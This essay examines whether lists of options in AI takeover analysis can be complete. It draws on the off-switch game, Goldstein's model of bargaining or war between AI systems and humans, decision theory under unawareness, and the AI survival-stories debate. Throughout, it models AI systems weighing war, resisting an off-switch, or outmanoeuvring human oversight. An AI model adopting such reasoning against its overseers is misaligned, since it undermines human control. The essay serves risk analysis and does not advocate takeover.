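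The off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, gives an AI three options: carry out an action, wait for a human to allow or stop it, or switch itself off. Suppose the AI wants what the human wants but is unsure whether the action would help. If the action is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, acting is worth 2 on average and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 6 on average if the human can tell whether the action would help and stops it when it wouldn't. Later versions change what the players know. An AI that has seen evidence the human lacks, for example, may do better to act than to wait, because the human might stop a useful action. These versions keep the same three options, so they don't test whether the result holds for a longer list.

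### Every way to divide the pot

Goldstein's bargaining model does not require the analyst to list deals one by one. The AI side's share of the disputed pot of resources can be any number from 0 to 1, so no division is missing. Let *w* be the AI side's chance of winning a war and *d* the fraction of the pot that war destroys. War is worth *w*(1 − *d*) to the AI side and (1 − *w*)(1 − *d*) to humans. A deal that gives the AI side a share *x* is better than war for both if

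*w*(1 − *d*) < *x* < 1 − (1 − *w*)(1 − *d*).

With the even odds and 20% losses of the takeover example, this again gives the range from 0.4 to 0.6. (Goldstein gives the upper limit as (1 − *w*)(1 − *d*), which must be a slip, because it would leave no range in this example.) The range has width *d* whatever the odds, so the more a war would destroy, the more deals are better than fighting it.

This list is infinite, but its entries differ only in how much each side gets. It excludes trade, which increases the total to be divided, and any arrangement for sharing something hard to divide. Goldstein's examples of things that are hard to divide are an off-switch and a right for AI systems to improve themselves. He sees no obvious compromise over either, because even a limited right to self-improvement would shift power towards the AI side. The two sides could toss a coin for the off-switch,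 which would give them the same odds as an evenly matched war without the destruction. But the loser would have to honour the result, and an AI that agreed to an off-switch would give up some of its power to resist later.

Agreeing on how to divide today's pot also doesn't settle how later pots will be divided. Suppose the pot is worth 1 now and 10 later, and the AI side's chance of winning will rise from 50% to 90% in between. If humans fight now, they can expect 0.5 × 0.8 × 11 = 4.4, because the winner keeps the 80% that survives in both periods. If they make peace now, they can get at most 28% of the later pot, since the AI side would rather fight than accept less than 72%. Even if the AI side gave humans the whole pot today, they would end up with at most 1 + 2.8 = 3.8, so no division of today's pot prevents this war. A binding promise about later shares would prevent it, but Goldstein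 doubts that AI systems could credibly make one.

The model also treats war as one option with one level of losses, although Goldstein stresses that the sides would choose how far to escalate, a choice he covers in a separate game of total and limited war. The line also omits his own advice to humans. He suggests measuring AI capabilities better, slowing their growth, and giving AI systems a territory of their own, possibly Antarctica. These proposals work mainly by changing the odds of victory, what each side believes about those odds, or the chance that a bargain or a limit on fighting will hold, rather than by dividing the pot.

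Goldstein also thinks that human leaders may overlook bargaining with AI systems and so act as if they were certain to win. They would then value war at 0.8, which leaves less than an AI side would accept if it considered the odds even. In that case, the leaders would be missing bargaining from their own list of options, even though Goldstein's list includes every division.

### Changing a model and quoting it

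The best reason to justify a list by a model is that critics can see which assumption produced a conclusion and change it. Someone who thinks an AI could calm its overseers can add that option to Saklakov's model and recalculate the threshold in one line. Someone who thinks attacks could be limited can see which of Salib and Goldstein's arguments to challenge. A conditional conclusion also stays true when someone discovers a new option. Two players with only the moves and payoffs in Salib and Goldstein's model would still both attack, even if real humans and AIs turn out to have other moves.

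People tend to quote a model's conclusion without the condition it depends on. Saklakov cites Salib and Goldstein, among others, for the claim that conflict is often the default outcome when there are many actors, but Salib and Goldstein's game has two players. He does the same with his own results. He derives a cost above which an AI does better to avoid confrontation, and his table of examples includes a far-sighted AI that would lose by fighting because confrontation would cost it 50*r*. Yet he states that a misaligned AI will gain from taking over unless its reward function is "pathologically constructed" to favour shutdown. He concludes that a powerful AI with long-term goals "will default to a confrontational strategy" unless strong alignment or extraordinary outside controls prevent it. That sentence omits the model's assumptions that the AI has two options and that one of them cannot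 fail.

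## The argument that no list can be closed

Both defences described so far limit the options, one by logic and the other by assumption. Sceptics reply that people who draw up a list may be unaware of a possibility, and that nothing would alert them to the omission. For example, people can't assign even a low probability, such as 1%, to AI systems bargaining if they have never thought of that possibility.

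### The catch-all

The statistician George Barnard raised this problem with Savage in a discussion published in 1962 and reprinted in *The "catch-all" factor* (2015). The probabilities of a set of hypotheses add up to one only if the set covers every possibility, and Barnard thought that nobody could list every hypothesis that might explain some data. The usual remedy is to add the hypothesis that the truth is something else, which the philosopher Abner Shimony named the catch-all hypothesis in 1970.

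The catch-all makes the list exhaustive, but it is very hard to calculate with. Suppose an AI side at war with humans offers a truce. Before the offer, an analyst thought it 50% likely that the AI side wanted a lasting settlement and 30% likely that it wanted time to grow stronger, and left 20% for the catch-all. The analyst also thinks an offer at this point had a 20% chance if the AI side wanted a settlement and a 60% chance if it wanted time. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that it wants time is now

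0.18 / (0.10 + 0.18 + 0.2*x*),

where *x* is the chance of an offer if the truth is something nobody has thought of. The answer is 64% if *x* is 0 and 37.5% if *x* is 1. Nobody can estimate *x* without knowing what the unspecified hypothesis is.

Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science*, thought the general problem was intractable because solving it would mean predicting the future of science. He recommended comparing the listed hypotheses only with each other. In the example, "wants time" is 1.8 times as likely as "wants a settlement" whatever *x* is. An analyst can use that ratio to judge which listed explanation is better, but to decide whether to accept the truce, the analyst also needs the chance that both are wrong.

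The catch-all also never disappears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* explains that when doctors discover a new disease, they split a new hypothesis off from the old catch-all and keep a smaller catch-all. De Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* defends catch-alls against the charge that they are defective. On her view, becoming aware of something means learning to draw a finer distinction within possibilities one already had. This makes the probabilities add up, but it does not supply a value for *x*.

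A catch-all option is even harder to use, because the analyst has to give it a utility. In the takeover example, resisting is worth 0.4 to humans, but "some other response" could be worth anything from 0 to 1.

### Theories nobody had thought of

The mere possibility that a list has a gap is no reason to expect one. The philosopher Kyle Stanford offered a reason in his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*. Scientists often accept a theory because they have ruled out its rivals, and this method works only if the right theory was among the candidates. Konstantinou (2022), in notes on Stanford's *The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, quotes the physicist Pierre Duhem's version of the worry: "Shall we ever dare to assert that no other hypothesis is imaginable?"

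Stanford's answer comes from the historical record. As Votsis puts it in a review of the book, scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that the evidence of their day supported about as well as the theories they accepted. For example, the observations that supported Newton's theory of gravity also fitted general relativity, which no one thought of for another two centuries. Charles Darwin thought that parents' bodies shed particles that build the same features in their children. According to Stanford, he never seriously considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both grew from the same inherited material. Stanford concludes that today's scientists are probably missing theories too.

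If whole scientific communities missed theories that were later accepted, a few analysts who have studied takeover for a few years have probably missed something too. New theories also bring new options. In 1900, no general could have listed the atomic bomb as an option, because no one knew about nuclear fission.

But the induction is somewhat weaker for options than for theories. A theory is meant to be true, so a true rival refutes it, whereas an option can be a good choice even if the list omits others. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson give the example of Iceland, which built its first hydropower plant in 1904, when some people saw imported coal as a viable alternative. The decision-makers did not know that coal damages the climate, which is now one of the best reasons for their choice, and they were probably unaware of modern wind and solar power. Steele and Stefánsson still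 think the decision was arguably right. Large-scale solar power was not available in 1904, so leaving it off the list did not make the decision worse.

*A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* objects that nobody has defined which unconceived alternatives are relevant. Relevance is easy to define for options: an omitted option is relevant if it was available and better than everything on the list. The history of science does not show how often people miss such options, so evidence has to come from actual lists and from experiments on what people fail to list.

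Another critic, Moti Mizrahi, argues in *Historical Inductions, Unconceived Alternatives, and Unconceived Objections* (2016) that if Stanford's induction is sound, a parallel induction about philosophers makes Stanford's own kind of scepticism unworthy of belief. Sceptics about lists face the same difficulty, since someone may yet think of a good objection to their argument. They can accept this if they claim only that a list is likely to have a gap.

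### Making room for a new possibility

When people discover a new possibility, they have to take its probability from the possibilities they already considered. The economists Karni and Vierø (2013) proposed in *Reverse Bayesianism* that the ratios between the old probabilities should stay the same.

Suppose humans consider offering the AI side half of everything. An analyst assigns a probability of 0.5 to the AI side keeping the bargain, 0.3 to it refusing, and 0.2 to it accepting and later breaking its word. The analyst then realises that the AI systems might split, with some accepting and others fighting on. If the analyst assigns 0.1 to this possibility and keeps the old ones in the same proportions, they become 0.45, 0.27 and 0.18.

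Before the discovery, the expected value of making the offer was 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.37, if a refusal leads to war and a broken bargain leaves humans with nothing. Afterwards it is 0.333 plus 0.1 times the value to humans of a split among the AI systems. The offer is now better than immediate resistance, which is worth 0.4, only if a split would be worth more than 0.67 to humans. Reverse Bayesianism doesn't determine the value of a split or its probability of 0.1.

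Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that even the ratios should sometimes change. In one example, your partner has told you she is working late, but you see her enter your best friend's house. You suspect an affair, though you also consider that they may simply be good friends. Someone then suggests that the two may be planning you a surprise party, which had not occurred to you. An affair now seems less likely relative to their simply being good friends. Similarly, an analyst who realises that AI systems can split may conclude that they would find promises harder to keep. Steele and Stefánsson therefore suggest keeping the old ratio between two possibilities only when the newly recognised possibility is not evidence for one over the other.

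In *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, Mahtani (2021) gives a pair of cases that defeats this version too. In the first, you are staying with Bob, a tenant who shares a flat with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You give each of them a 0.5 probability of being the singer. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. A natural revision is 0.4 for the landlord, 0.4 for Bob and 0.2 for the other tenant, which raises the probability that the singer is a tenant from 0.5 to 0.6.

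In the second case, someone is about to toss a fair coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You then learn that some coins show Stonehenge instead. The probability of heads should stay at 0.5, and the probability you give Stonehenge should come entirely from the lion's. The two cases have the same formal structure, but the sensible revisions differ, so no rule that uses only the old probabilities can give the right revision in both.

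Mahtani argues that people already have attitudes to possibilities they have never consciously considered. For example, someone visiting Bob for the first time in what looks like shared housing would be mildly surprised to meet another tenant, while an old friend of Bob's would be astonished. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) responds to her cases by arguing that people first revise their picture of what is possible and only then extend their beliefs to it.

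The difference between Mahtani's two cases matters for estimates of takeover risk. Suppose an analyst thinks hacking is the only route to takeover, then learns that an AI might also succeed by persuasion. If the analyst based the estimate of total risk on the odds of successful hacking, the case resembles the flat, and the estimate should rise. If the analyst based it on something else, such as a general judgement about how far AI systems will outmatch humans, the case may resemble the coin. The estimate then stays the same, and hacking accounts for less of it.

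### Planning to be surprised

People can often predict that they will discover a new possibility without being able to predict which one. Steele and Stefánsson build their account in *Beyond Uncertainty* on this difference. People learn which kinds of situations often produce surprises. Solar radiation management, for example, would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, and even its supporters admit that scientists cannot yet predict its global effects. Someone deciding whether to use it should include unidentified consequences in the decision table. Steele and Stefánsson also defend a principle they call Awareness Reflection, which ties a person's present beliefs to those they expect to hold after becoming more aware. Karni and Vierø (2014) similarly assign a probability to discovering an unknown consequence and a utility to the consequence itself, although it may not exist.

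Suppose resisting now is worth 0.4 to humans, and waiting a month and then resisting from a weaker position is worth 0.35. During the month they have a probability *q* of thinking of an option worth 0.5. Waiting is then worth 0.35(1 − *q*) + 0.5*q*, which exceeds 0.4 if *q* is above 1/3. An analyst can make this comparison without knowing what the new option would be, but needs estimates of *q* and of the option's value. These estimates might come from how often planners in similar situations found something better, but no one has such a record for AI takeover.

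### Players who see different games

Unawareness becomes more complicated when there are two sides, because each may have thought of moves that the other has not. *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007) starts with a simple game that can be retold as a takeover story. Humans control a data centre. If they keep it, each side gets a payoff of 1. If they lend it to the AI systems, the AI systems can either use it for themselves, which gives humans 0 and the AI systems 2, or run a joint project on it, which gives humans 2 and the AI systems 3.

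If both sides have thought of the joint project, the AI systems will choose it, so humans should lend. Humans who have not thought of it expect to get 0 from lending, so they keep the data centre. Humans who have thought of it may also keep the data centre if they doubt that the AI side has. If they think there is a probability *p* that it hasn't, lending is worth 2(1 − *p*) to them, which is more than the 1 they get from keeping the data centre only if *p* is below one half. If *p* is 0.6, each side ends up with 1 even when both have thought of the project.

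Nobody can write a full strategy for situations they cannot conceive of, so Halpern and Rêgo give each player a separate strategy for every game the player might at some point believe is the real one. In what they call a generalized Nash equilibrium, each strategy is a best response within its own game. They prove that every game of this kind has at least one such equilibrium.

Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper developed a similar approach, in which a collection of games runs from poorer to richer descriptions of the same situation. Schipper (2023) explains in *Conditional dominance in games with unawareness* that a player's information at any point determines which positions she considers possible and which games she is aware of. He shows that modellers can still shorten a list by repeatedly removing strictly dominated strategies, as long as they test for dominance separately,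 given what each player knows and is aware of at each point.

These models show what happens when players have incomplete lists, but they do not help anyone complete one. In Halpern and Rêgo's framework, an omniscient modeller knows every move, and the players' partial views derive from the modeller's game. A human who studies takeover is in the position of a player. A player who suspects she is missing something can add a "virtual move" to her picture of the game, which stands for a move by the other side that she cannot describe, and guess what it would be worth. Halpern and Rêgo compare this to a chess program that searches a certain number of moves ahead and then scores the position. They note that a country that suspects its enemy has an unknown technology may become more willing to make peace. The guess could be wrong, because the unknown move may not exist.

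### Opponents with better ideas

The argument is strongest when the other side is more capable. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the term "Vingean uncertainty", after the novelist Vernor Vinge, to describe facing a much more intelligent agent. The more capable the agent is, the harder its actions are to predict and the easier the result is to predict. The programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could not predict its exact moves, but they knew that it would steer towards a win. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* describes this unpredictability as unavoidable, since anyone who builds a program that plays better than any human gives up the ability to predict its exact moves unaided. *What is Vingean uncertainty?* points out that an opponent that picked reasonable-looking moves at random would be just as hard to predict, but there would be no reason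 to expect it to win.

This makes omissions from a list of AI actions worse than the ones Stanford describes. An opponent has a reason to look for an attack that its enemy has overlooked and can then choose it, whereas no opponent decides which physical theory is true. A missing AI action can also change the value of everything on the human list. If the AI side has an unlisted way to disable human weapons, for instance, resisting is worth less than 0.4, and so is any bargain that depends on the threat of resistance.

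Chess is a poor example of a missing option, because a novice can list every legal move in a position and still lose by not seeing where the moves lead. Yudkowsky's related idea of cognitive uncontainability fits takeover better. An agent is uncontainable in a domain if a person cannot hold all its possible strategies in mind or say precisely what it can and cannot do there. *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015) notes that a strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice on the board but easy to contain in the wider world, because the novice knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. An AI that can write software, hire people and move money is not confined to such a narrow domain. Confidence that it would win still has to come from evidence about its abilities and resources, and Yudkowsky rejects the idea that people can know nothing about minds more capable than their own.

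### What no option can do

The best reply to the sceptic is that people can sometimes know the limits of what an option could achieve without knowing what the option is. A chess player with only a king left cannot give checkmate, however skilled. We can know this without listing the player's possible strategies, because it follows from which pieces are left.

A similar limit applies to bargaining in the takeover example. Humans can get at most 0.6 from any voluntary arrangement that divides the existing resources, including arrangements nobody has proposed, because an AI side that knows its odds would rather fight than accept less than 0.4. If humans can already get a reliable even split, worth 0.5, a better treaty could add no more than 0.1. This ceiling depends on its assumptions, and it could rise if trade increased the total or a new weapon lowered what the AI side expects from war.

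There are also limits on what anyone can know. The research group AI Impacts, in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk on the table. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown about 244 million times, to a few centimetres, which is the size of the disks. No one, however intelligent, can predict the ball's path beyond that point, because no one can measure its starting position precisely enough. A takeover plan that required such a prediction would fail. But a player can use the flippers to keep the ball in play without predicting 12 bounces ahead, and an AI could likewise correct its plan as events unfolded.

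The forum post *Playing in the dark* suggests a social limit on what a superintelligence could do. It describes one historical dispute as a contest over legitimacy and obligation, and does not see how a superintelligence could settle it. The post makes a different point about the Vietnam War, which was a catastrophe even though the US government had recruited brilliant technical people and its officials reasoned carefully. Neither case is as strong as the pinball calculation, because failing to imagine a solution does not show that there is none, and a superintelligence might succeed where clever people failed.

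Some limits on what an AI can do are more certain than others. No one expects an AI to send a signal faster than light. The claim that an AI cannot communicate because its network cable is unplugged is less secure, because it assumes that the cable was the only channel, and a list of channels can have gaps like any other list. Even so, a limit is often easier to justify than a complete list, because one argument can cover many options at once.

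The sceptic's argument therefore rules out certainty about most lists, but not the use of lists. An analyst may correctly rank two responses, such as resistance and an even split, without having thought of any others. If the better one is close to a well-supported ceiling on how good any response could be, the analyst can also say how much a missing option could add. If it is far below the ceiling, the analyst can claim only that it is the best option anyone has considered, and should be slow to recommend anything irreversible. *Open-minded updatelessness* raises the same concern about advanced AI systems. An AI that commits early has had less time to think, and may later discover something that would have changed its plan, such as an idea of fairness held by the people it is bargaining with.

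## Lists that claim only the main options

A list can have a gap and still be good enough for its purpose. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) describe four ways humanity might survive powerful AI and call them "the four main paths", which leaves room for others. The journal Philosophy of AI invited commentaries on the preprint in a *Call for Papers*. One of the researchers who responded disputed whether the list was complete, and Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answered their critics in December 2025.

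### Two premises and four stories

Cappelen and colleagues start from an argument with two premises. The first is that AI systems will become powerful enough to threaten humanity's survival, and the second is that if they do, they will destroy humanity. They look a few thousand years ahead and count three outcomes as destruction: extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so severe that people can no longer make meaningful choices. They do not count a loss of political control alone. If AI systems seized the world's governments but left people free to run their private lives, humanity would have survived a takeover. The four stories are therefore ways to survive AI, and some versions of them include a takeover.

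If both premises are true, AI destroys humanity. So if humanity survives, at least one premise is false. Either AI systems never become extremely powerful, or they do and humanity survives anyway. This first division is exhaustive by logic alone, like the yes-or-no trees discussed earlier.

The authors then name two ways for each premise to fail, and each of the resulting stories recommends its own response.

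| Survival story | Why humanity survives | Main difficulties | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | The science is too hard for anyone to build extremely powerful AI | AI keeps improving as developers add computing power, and millions of merely human-level AIs might be dangerous enough | Work on lesser harms, such as misinformation |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | Developers are in a race, and each gains by continuing | Use AI accidents to win support for a ban |
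| Alignment | The goals of AI systems keep them from destroying humanity | Scarce resources and human attempts at control bring AI systems into conflict with people | Do alignment research and treat AI systems well |
| Oversight | Humans reliably detect and disable AI systems that aim to destroy humanity | Every safety measure can fail, and small risks build up over thousands of years | Build tools for monitoring and shutdown |

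These four need not cover every possibility. AI research might stall because investors lose interest, even if the science is feasible and no one has banned the research. The paper mentions a shortage of funding in a footnote and leaves open which plateau it belongs to, but a shortage is neither a scientific barrier nor a ban. A war or an economic collapse could also end the research without killing most people.

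The other half of the list has a similar gap. Once extremely powerful AI exists, either some system aims to destroy humanity or none does. If none does and humanity survives, the alignment story reasonably describes what happened. If some system does and humanity still survives, something must have kept it from succeeding. In the oversight story, humans stop it, but other AI systems could also stop it, or its attempt could go wrong.

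### How a missing story hides a response

The recommended responses can conflict. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Since the city survives, nobody sees an urgent need to ban further research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. Someone who expects a ban to save humanity therefore has to consider that preventing accidents can make a ban less likely, while someone who relies on oversight can ignore this.

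The authors recommend "accident leveraging", which means using the accidents that do occur to push for a ban. They do not conclude that people should let accidents happen, but they think this strategy may favour making companies pay for harm afterwards over requiring a licence beforehand, because licensing prevents more accidents. The alignment story leads to quite different proposals, including rights for AI systems and investment in the space industry, which could ease competition for resources on Earth.

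If a survival story is missing from the list, its response is likely to be missing too. Suppose humanity's best hope is that many rival AI systems keep each other in check. Governments would then want to stop any one system from getting far ahead and make it hard for systems to join forces. Neither policy follows from any of the four stories. Someone who hopes for oversight might even prefer a few large developers, because inspectors could watch them more easily. A missing story leaves no gap in the list of responses if people could do nothing to bring it about, as with a rescue by friendly aliens.

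A response can also be overlooked when the list includes the story it falls under. Three routes to a ban are described under "cultural plateau": people reflect on the danger, AI systems persuade people to stop, or accidents frighten them. In a commentary called *Automation and its Discontents*, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred propose another, in which unrest over rapid automation builds support for a ban. They advise people concerned with AI safety to make use of that disruption. The list covers their route, since it also ends in a ban, but readers would be unlikely to think of it from the label alone.

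In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues doubt the route would work. Labour unrest has usually only delayed automation, and unrest in Europe would do little to change policy in China or the United States. Rapid automation might also make a ban harder by tying the economy more closely to AI.

### Multiplying the chances of failure

Cappelen and colleagues also use the four stories to estimate the probability that AI destroys humanity. They treat the stories as layers of protection, so destruction requires every layer to fail. Let *s*₁ be the chance of a technical plateau. Let *s*₂ be the chance of a cultural plateau if there is no technical one, *s*₃ the chance of alignment if both plateaus fail, and *s*₄ the chance of oversight if everything else fails. Then

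P(destruction) = (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)(1 − *s*₃)(1 − *s*₄).

The layers do not have to be independent, because each layer's chance of success is conditional on the earlier layers having failed. If each of the four layers has a 0.5 chance of success, the probability of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

The formula gives the probability that all four stories fail. This equals the probability of destruction only if no other story could save humanity. The paper acknowledges this assumption and suggests adding an entry for "other survival stories", but leaves that to the reader. Let *r* be the chance that some unlisted story saves humanity after the four listed ones have failed. Adding the entry multiplies the result by (1 − *r*).

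The paper concludes that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". The last column of this table shows how large *r* must be to bring each of the paper's sample estimates down to 5%.

| | *s*₁ | *s*₂ | *s*₃ | *s*₄ | Probability of destruction | *r* that lowers it to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01% | already lower |
| Moderate optimist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.25% | 0.20 |
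| Alignment fan | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 21.6% | 0.77 |
| Cultural plateau fan | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 47.9% | 0.90 |
| Pessimist | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 65.6% | 0.92 |

According to the paper, there is no obvious reason why extra stories would vindicate the strong optimist. The arithmetic supports this, since *r* would have to be about 0.998 to bring 6.25% down to 0.01%. The moderate optimist's estimate, however, falls below the paper's 5% threshold if *r* is anything above 0.2. It is hard to say whether 0.2 is high. It means that humanity survives one time in five by an unlisted route, after the science has proved feasible, no ban has held, some AI system has set out to destroy humanity, and humans have failed to stop it.

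Errors about the listed stories can matter just as much. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc argues that Cappelen and colleagues have not shown alignment to be especially doubtful, because nation-states have conflicting goals too, and people who want some power don't always want more of it regardless of the consequences. Cappelen and colleagues answer that states deter each other because they have comparable strength, whereas humans may be unable to deter a superintelligent AI. If Svarc's arguments persuaded the moderate optimist to raise the chance of alignment from 0.5 to 0.6, the risk would fall to 5%, the same result as with an *r* of 0.2.

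Two of the preprint's figures need correcting. It states that the strong optimist considers survival 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does, but that ratio is for destruction, which the pessimist considers more likely. The ratio for survival is about 2.9, since the optimist puts it at 99.99% and the pessimist at 34.39%. The preprint also gives a range of 24% to 81% for someone who puts each story's chance between 0.05 and 0.25. The lower figure should be about 32% (0.75⁴), and 24% is the result for five stories.

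### Cases that do not fit

Cappelen and colleagues discuss several ways to survive that do not fit neatly under alignment or oversight, and they treat most of them as special cases of one or the other. The list really covers such a case only if the case fits the story's definition and shares its difficulties and recommended response.

**Human-AI merger.** People might upload their minds and merge with the AI systems they created. The authors count this as alignment, because the AI systems would spare humanity as one of their own. This fits the definition, since the AI systems' goals explain why humanity survives. But it is unclear whether humanity would survive at all. The authors quote the legal scholar Richard Posner, who remarked that we think of early hominids as extinct "rather than as having become us". A longer list of stories would not settle this question, because the disagreement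 is about what counts as survival.

**Rescue by outsiders.** God, aliens or whoever runs the simulation we live in might step in. The authors call this a very special case of oversight, although their definition of oversight says that "we" detect and disable dangerous systems. They admit that it may escape the difficulties they raise for oversight. Oversight also calls for better monitoring tools, which would not bring a rescuer. How this case is classified matters little in practice, because it is so unlikely and people can do nothing about it.

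**Luck.** Every attempt to destroy humanity might fail by chance. The paper places this case under neither story and dismisses it because humanity would have to be lucky again and again. If humanity had a 90% chance of getting through each century by luck, it would have about a 4% chance of getting through thirty centuries. But this argument depends on the long time frame. An analyst who cares about the next hundred years cannot dismiss a 90% chance of survival just because the luck would eventually run out.

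**Rival AIs.** Several misaligned AI systems might fail to destroy humanity because they are locked in stable conflict with each other. The paper calls this "another limit case of oversight" and says that one of its objections to oversight applies here too. According to that objection, the balance between safety and danger will fluctuate as AI systems gain new abilities, and over thousands of years some dangerous period is likely to be fatal. But humans do not detect or disable anything in this case, and tools for human monitoring might not help.

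If "oversight" covers human inspectors, aliens and rival AIs, it means only that something stops the AI systems. The non-plateau half of the list would then be complete, since either no powerful system aims to destroy humanity or something stops the ones that do. But broadening a category to complete a list makes it uninformative, and the same would happen to plateaus if they were stretched to cover everything that might halt research. The merger can be absorbed into an existing category because the original explanation still holds, whereas absorbing rival AIs removes the content that made "oversight" useful.

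### Upper and lower bounds

Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, objects that the stories may not cover every future in which humanity survives. His main example is a world with many superhuman AI systems, some or all of them misaligned, where others might stop any one that tried to take control. Similarly, he says, no human has yet caused an existential catastrophe because no individual is able to, and large groups who want one find it hard to coordinate. He argues that if no single AI system could destroy humanity, people might be as safe as they would be on a plateau, and the original paper's objections to oversight would not directly apply.

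The comparison assumes that AI systems would find it as hard to coordinate as people do. It also leaves out the danger to bystanders, since a war between AI systems could kill most people even if none of the systems intended it. Still, Dung only needs the case to have a significant probability, and the authors' argument doesn't rule that out.

Dung expects some to reply that an analyst can always complete the list by broadening a category or adding one for everything else. He answers that an estimate reflects only the scenarios the analyst had in mind, even if the category logically contains more. Suppose the moderate optimist gave oversight a 0.5 chance while thinking only of human monitoring and shutdown switches, and that rival AIs would save humanity in 30% of the cases where human oversight fails. The broader category then has a success chance of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65, and the risk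 falls from 6.25% to about 4.4%. If the analyst adds rival AIs to the oversight category but keeps the 0.5, the risk estimate stays at 6.25%, which is too high. Nobody can estimate the success chance of an "everything else" category, which is the usual problem with catch-alls.

Dung treats the product of the four failure probabilities as an upper bound on the risk, because any story the analyst missed could only lower the risk. The traditional method adds up the probabilities of particular routes to destruction, such as misaligned AI and deliberate misuse, so a missing route makes the total too low. He suggests using both methods to get a range.

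Suppose an analyst gives destruction by misaligned AI a 3% chance, and destruction by misuse a 2% chance if the first does not happen. Together these give a lower bound of 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.02, or about 4.9%. With the moderate optimist's figure as the upper bound, the risk lies between 4.9% and 6.25%. If the analyst instead gave misaligned AI a 10% chance, the lower bound would exceed the upper bound, so at least one estimate would have to be wrong. Dung sees this as an independent test of both lists. Passing the test proves little, though, because someone who is too optimistic about everything may produce two consistent figures that are both too low.

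The bounds also account only for omitted stories, not for errors in the probabilities of the listed ones. If the true chance of each survival story is 0.4 rather than 0.5, the probability that all four fail is about 13%. The upper bound of 6.25% is then too low unless unlisted stories make up the difference, which would require an *r* of about 0.52. The upper bound also assumes that each listed story is enough for survival.

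### Harms that build up

Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, questions whether each story is enough. She draws on *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024), which distinguishes decisive risks, in which an abrupt event destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, from accumulative ones. In the accumulative kind, many smaller disruptions wear down society's ability to recover, until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh thinks these disruptions could include misinformation, loss of privacy and damage to political and economic institutions, which people usually class as social harms rather than threats to human survival.

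Vredenburgh argues that a technical plateau does not rule out an accumulative catastrophe. AI systems of modest ability could spread through banks, governments and armies and make them more fragile. Suppose the moderate optimist is right that a technical plateau has a 50% chance, but one in ten of the futures counted as plateaus ends in such a catastrophe. That adds 5 percentage points to the risk, raising it from Dung's upper bound of 6.25% to 11.25%. The bound would be too low even though no survival story was missing.

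Cappelen and colleagues reply that their model can include slow catastrophes. They say that if weak AI systems drove humanity to extinction over hundreds of years, the systems were powerful enough to do so, and the case would not count as a technical plateau. This reply fixes the definition, but not an estimate made without considering such cases. In the example, the moderate optimist would have to lower the chance of a technical plateau to 45%. The chances of the later stories would also have to fall, because none of them saves humanity in the cases no longer counted as plateaus. The total would still be 11.25%.

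Slow harms also call for a different response. Vredenburgh compares them with a financial crisis. Deregulation led banks to hold less cash in reserve, but for a long time a bank in trouble could borrow from others, so no failure prompted stricter rules until the whole system had become fragile. A campaign that waits for an AI accident may likewise get no warning until it is too late. Central banks now run stress tests to calculate how banks would cope with a sudden shock. Vredenburgh wants researchers to develop ways to measure how vulnerable social systems are to AI. This response does not appear in the discussion of any of the four stories.

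She also raises the problem that the precautionary principle can give different results depending on how the options are described. The principle says, roughly, that a decision-maker should avoid policies whose likelihood of very serious harm is above some threshold. If a government considers one new AI system at a time, each adds very little risk and the principle never applies. If it considers the whole series of systems as a single choice, the principle may require a ban. Cappelen and colleagues reply that a government should take into account that each year of development makes later development harder to stop. They add that the accumulated risk will eventually cross any threshold, though they agree that it may be hard in practice to tell when.

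Vredenburgh's other objection concerns which outcomes the authors count as destruction. AI systems might compete with humans for resources until the average person's life was so poor that she would consider the result as bad as extinction. The authors concede that their definition excludes this outcome, but they suspect that including it would make little difference. They offer what they call a naive model with three possible futures: humans and AIs coexist peacefully, humans control AIs, or AIs control humans. They find it hard to see how either of the first two could lead to lasting misery. In the third, they say, the AIs would seem to have to intend the misery, and competition for resources would give them as much reason to push people below subsistence as to stop at subsistence.

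This reply depends on another short list, with three options. One of them, "Humans control AIs", includes a future in which a few hundred people control the AIs and keep everyone else poor. That could last a long time without any AI intending it. The list also omits a future in which nobody is in control and markets gradually direct resources away from people.

### The absent party guest

In response to Dung, Cappelen and colleagues say they are happy to add a fifth survival story for worlds with many AI systems. They discuss a version in which aligned AIs restrain misaligned ones, and connect it with research on scalable oversight, which they describe as methods for weaker AIs to control stronger ones. They say very little about the version in which all the AI systems are misaligned and merely block each other, although Dung allowed for it and so did they when they first described rival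 AIs.

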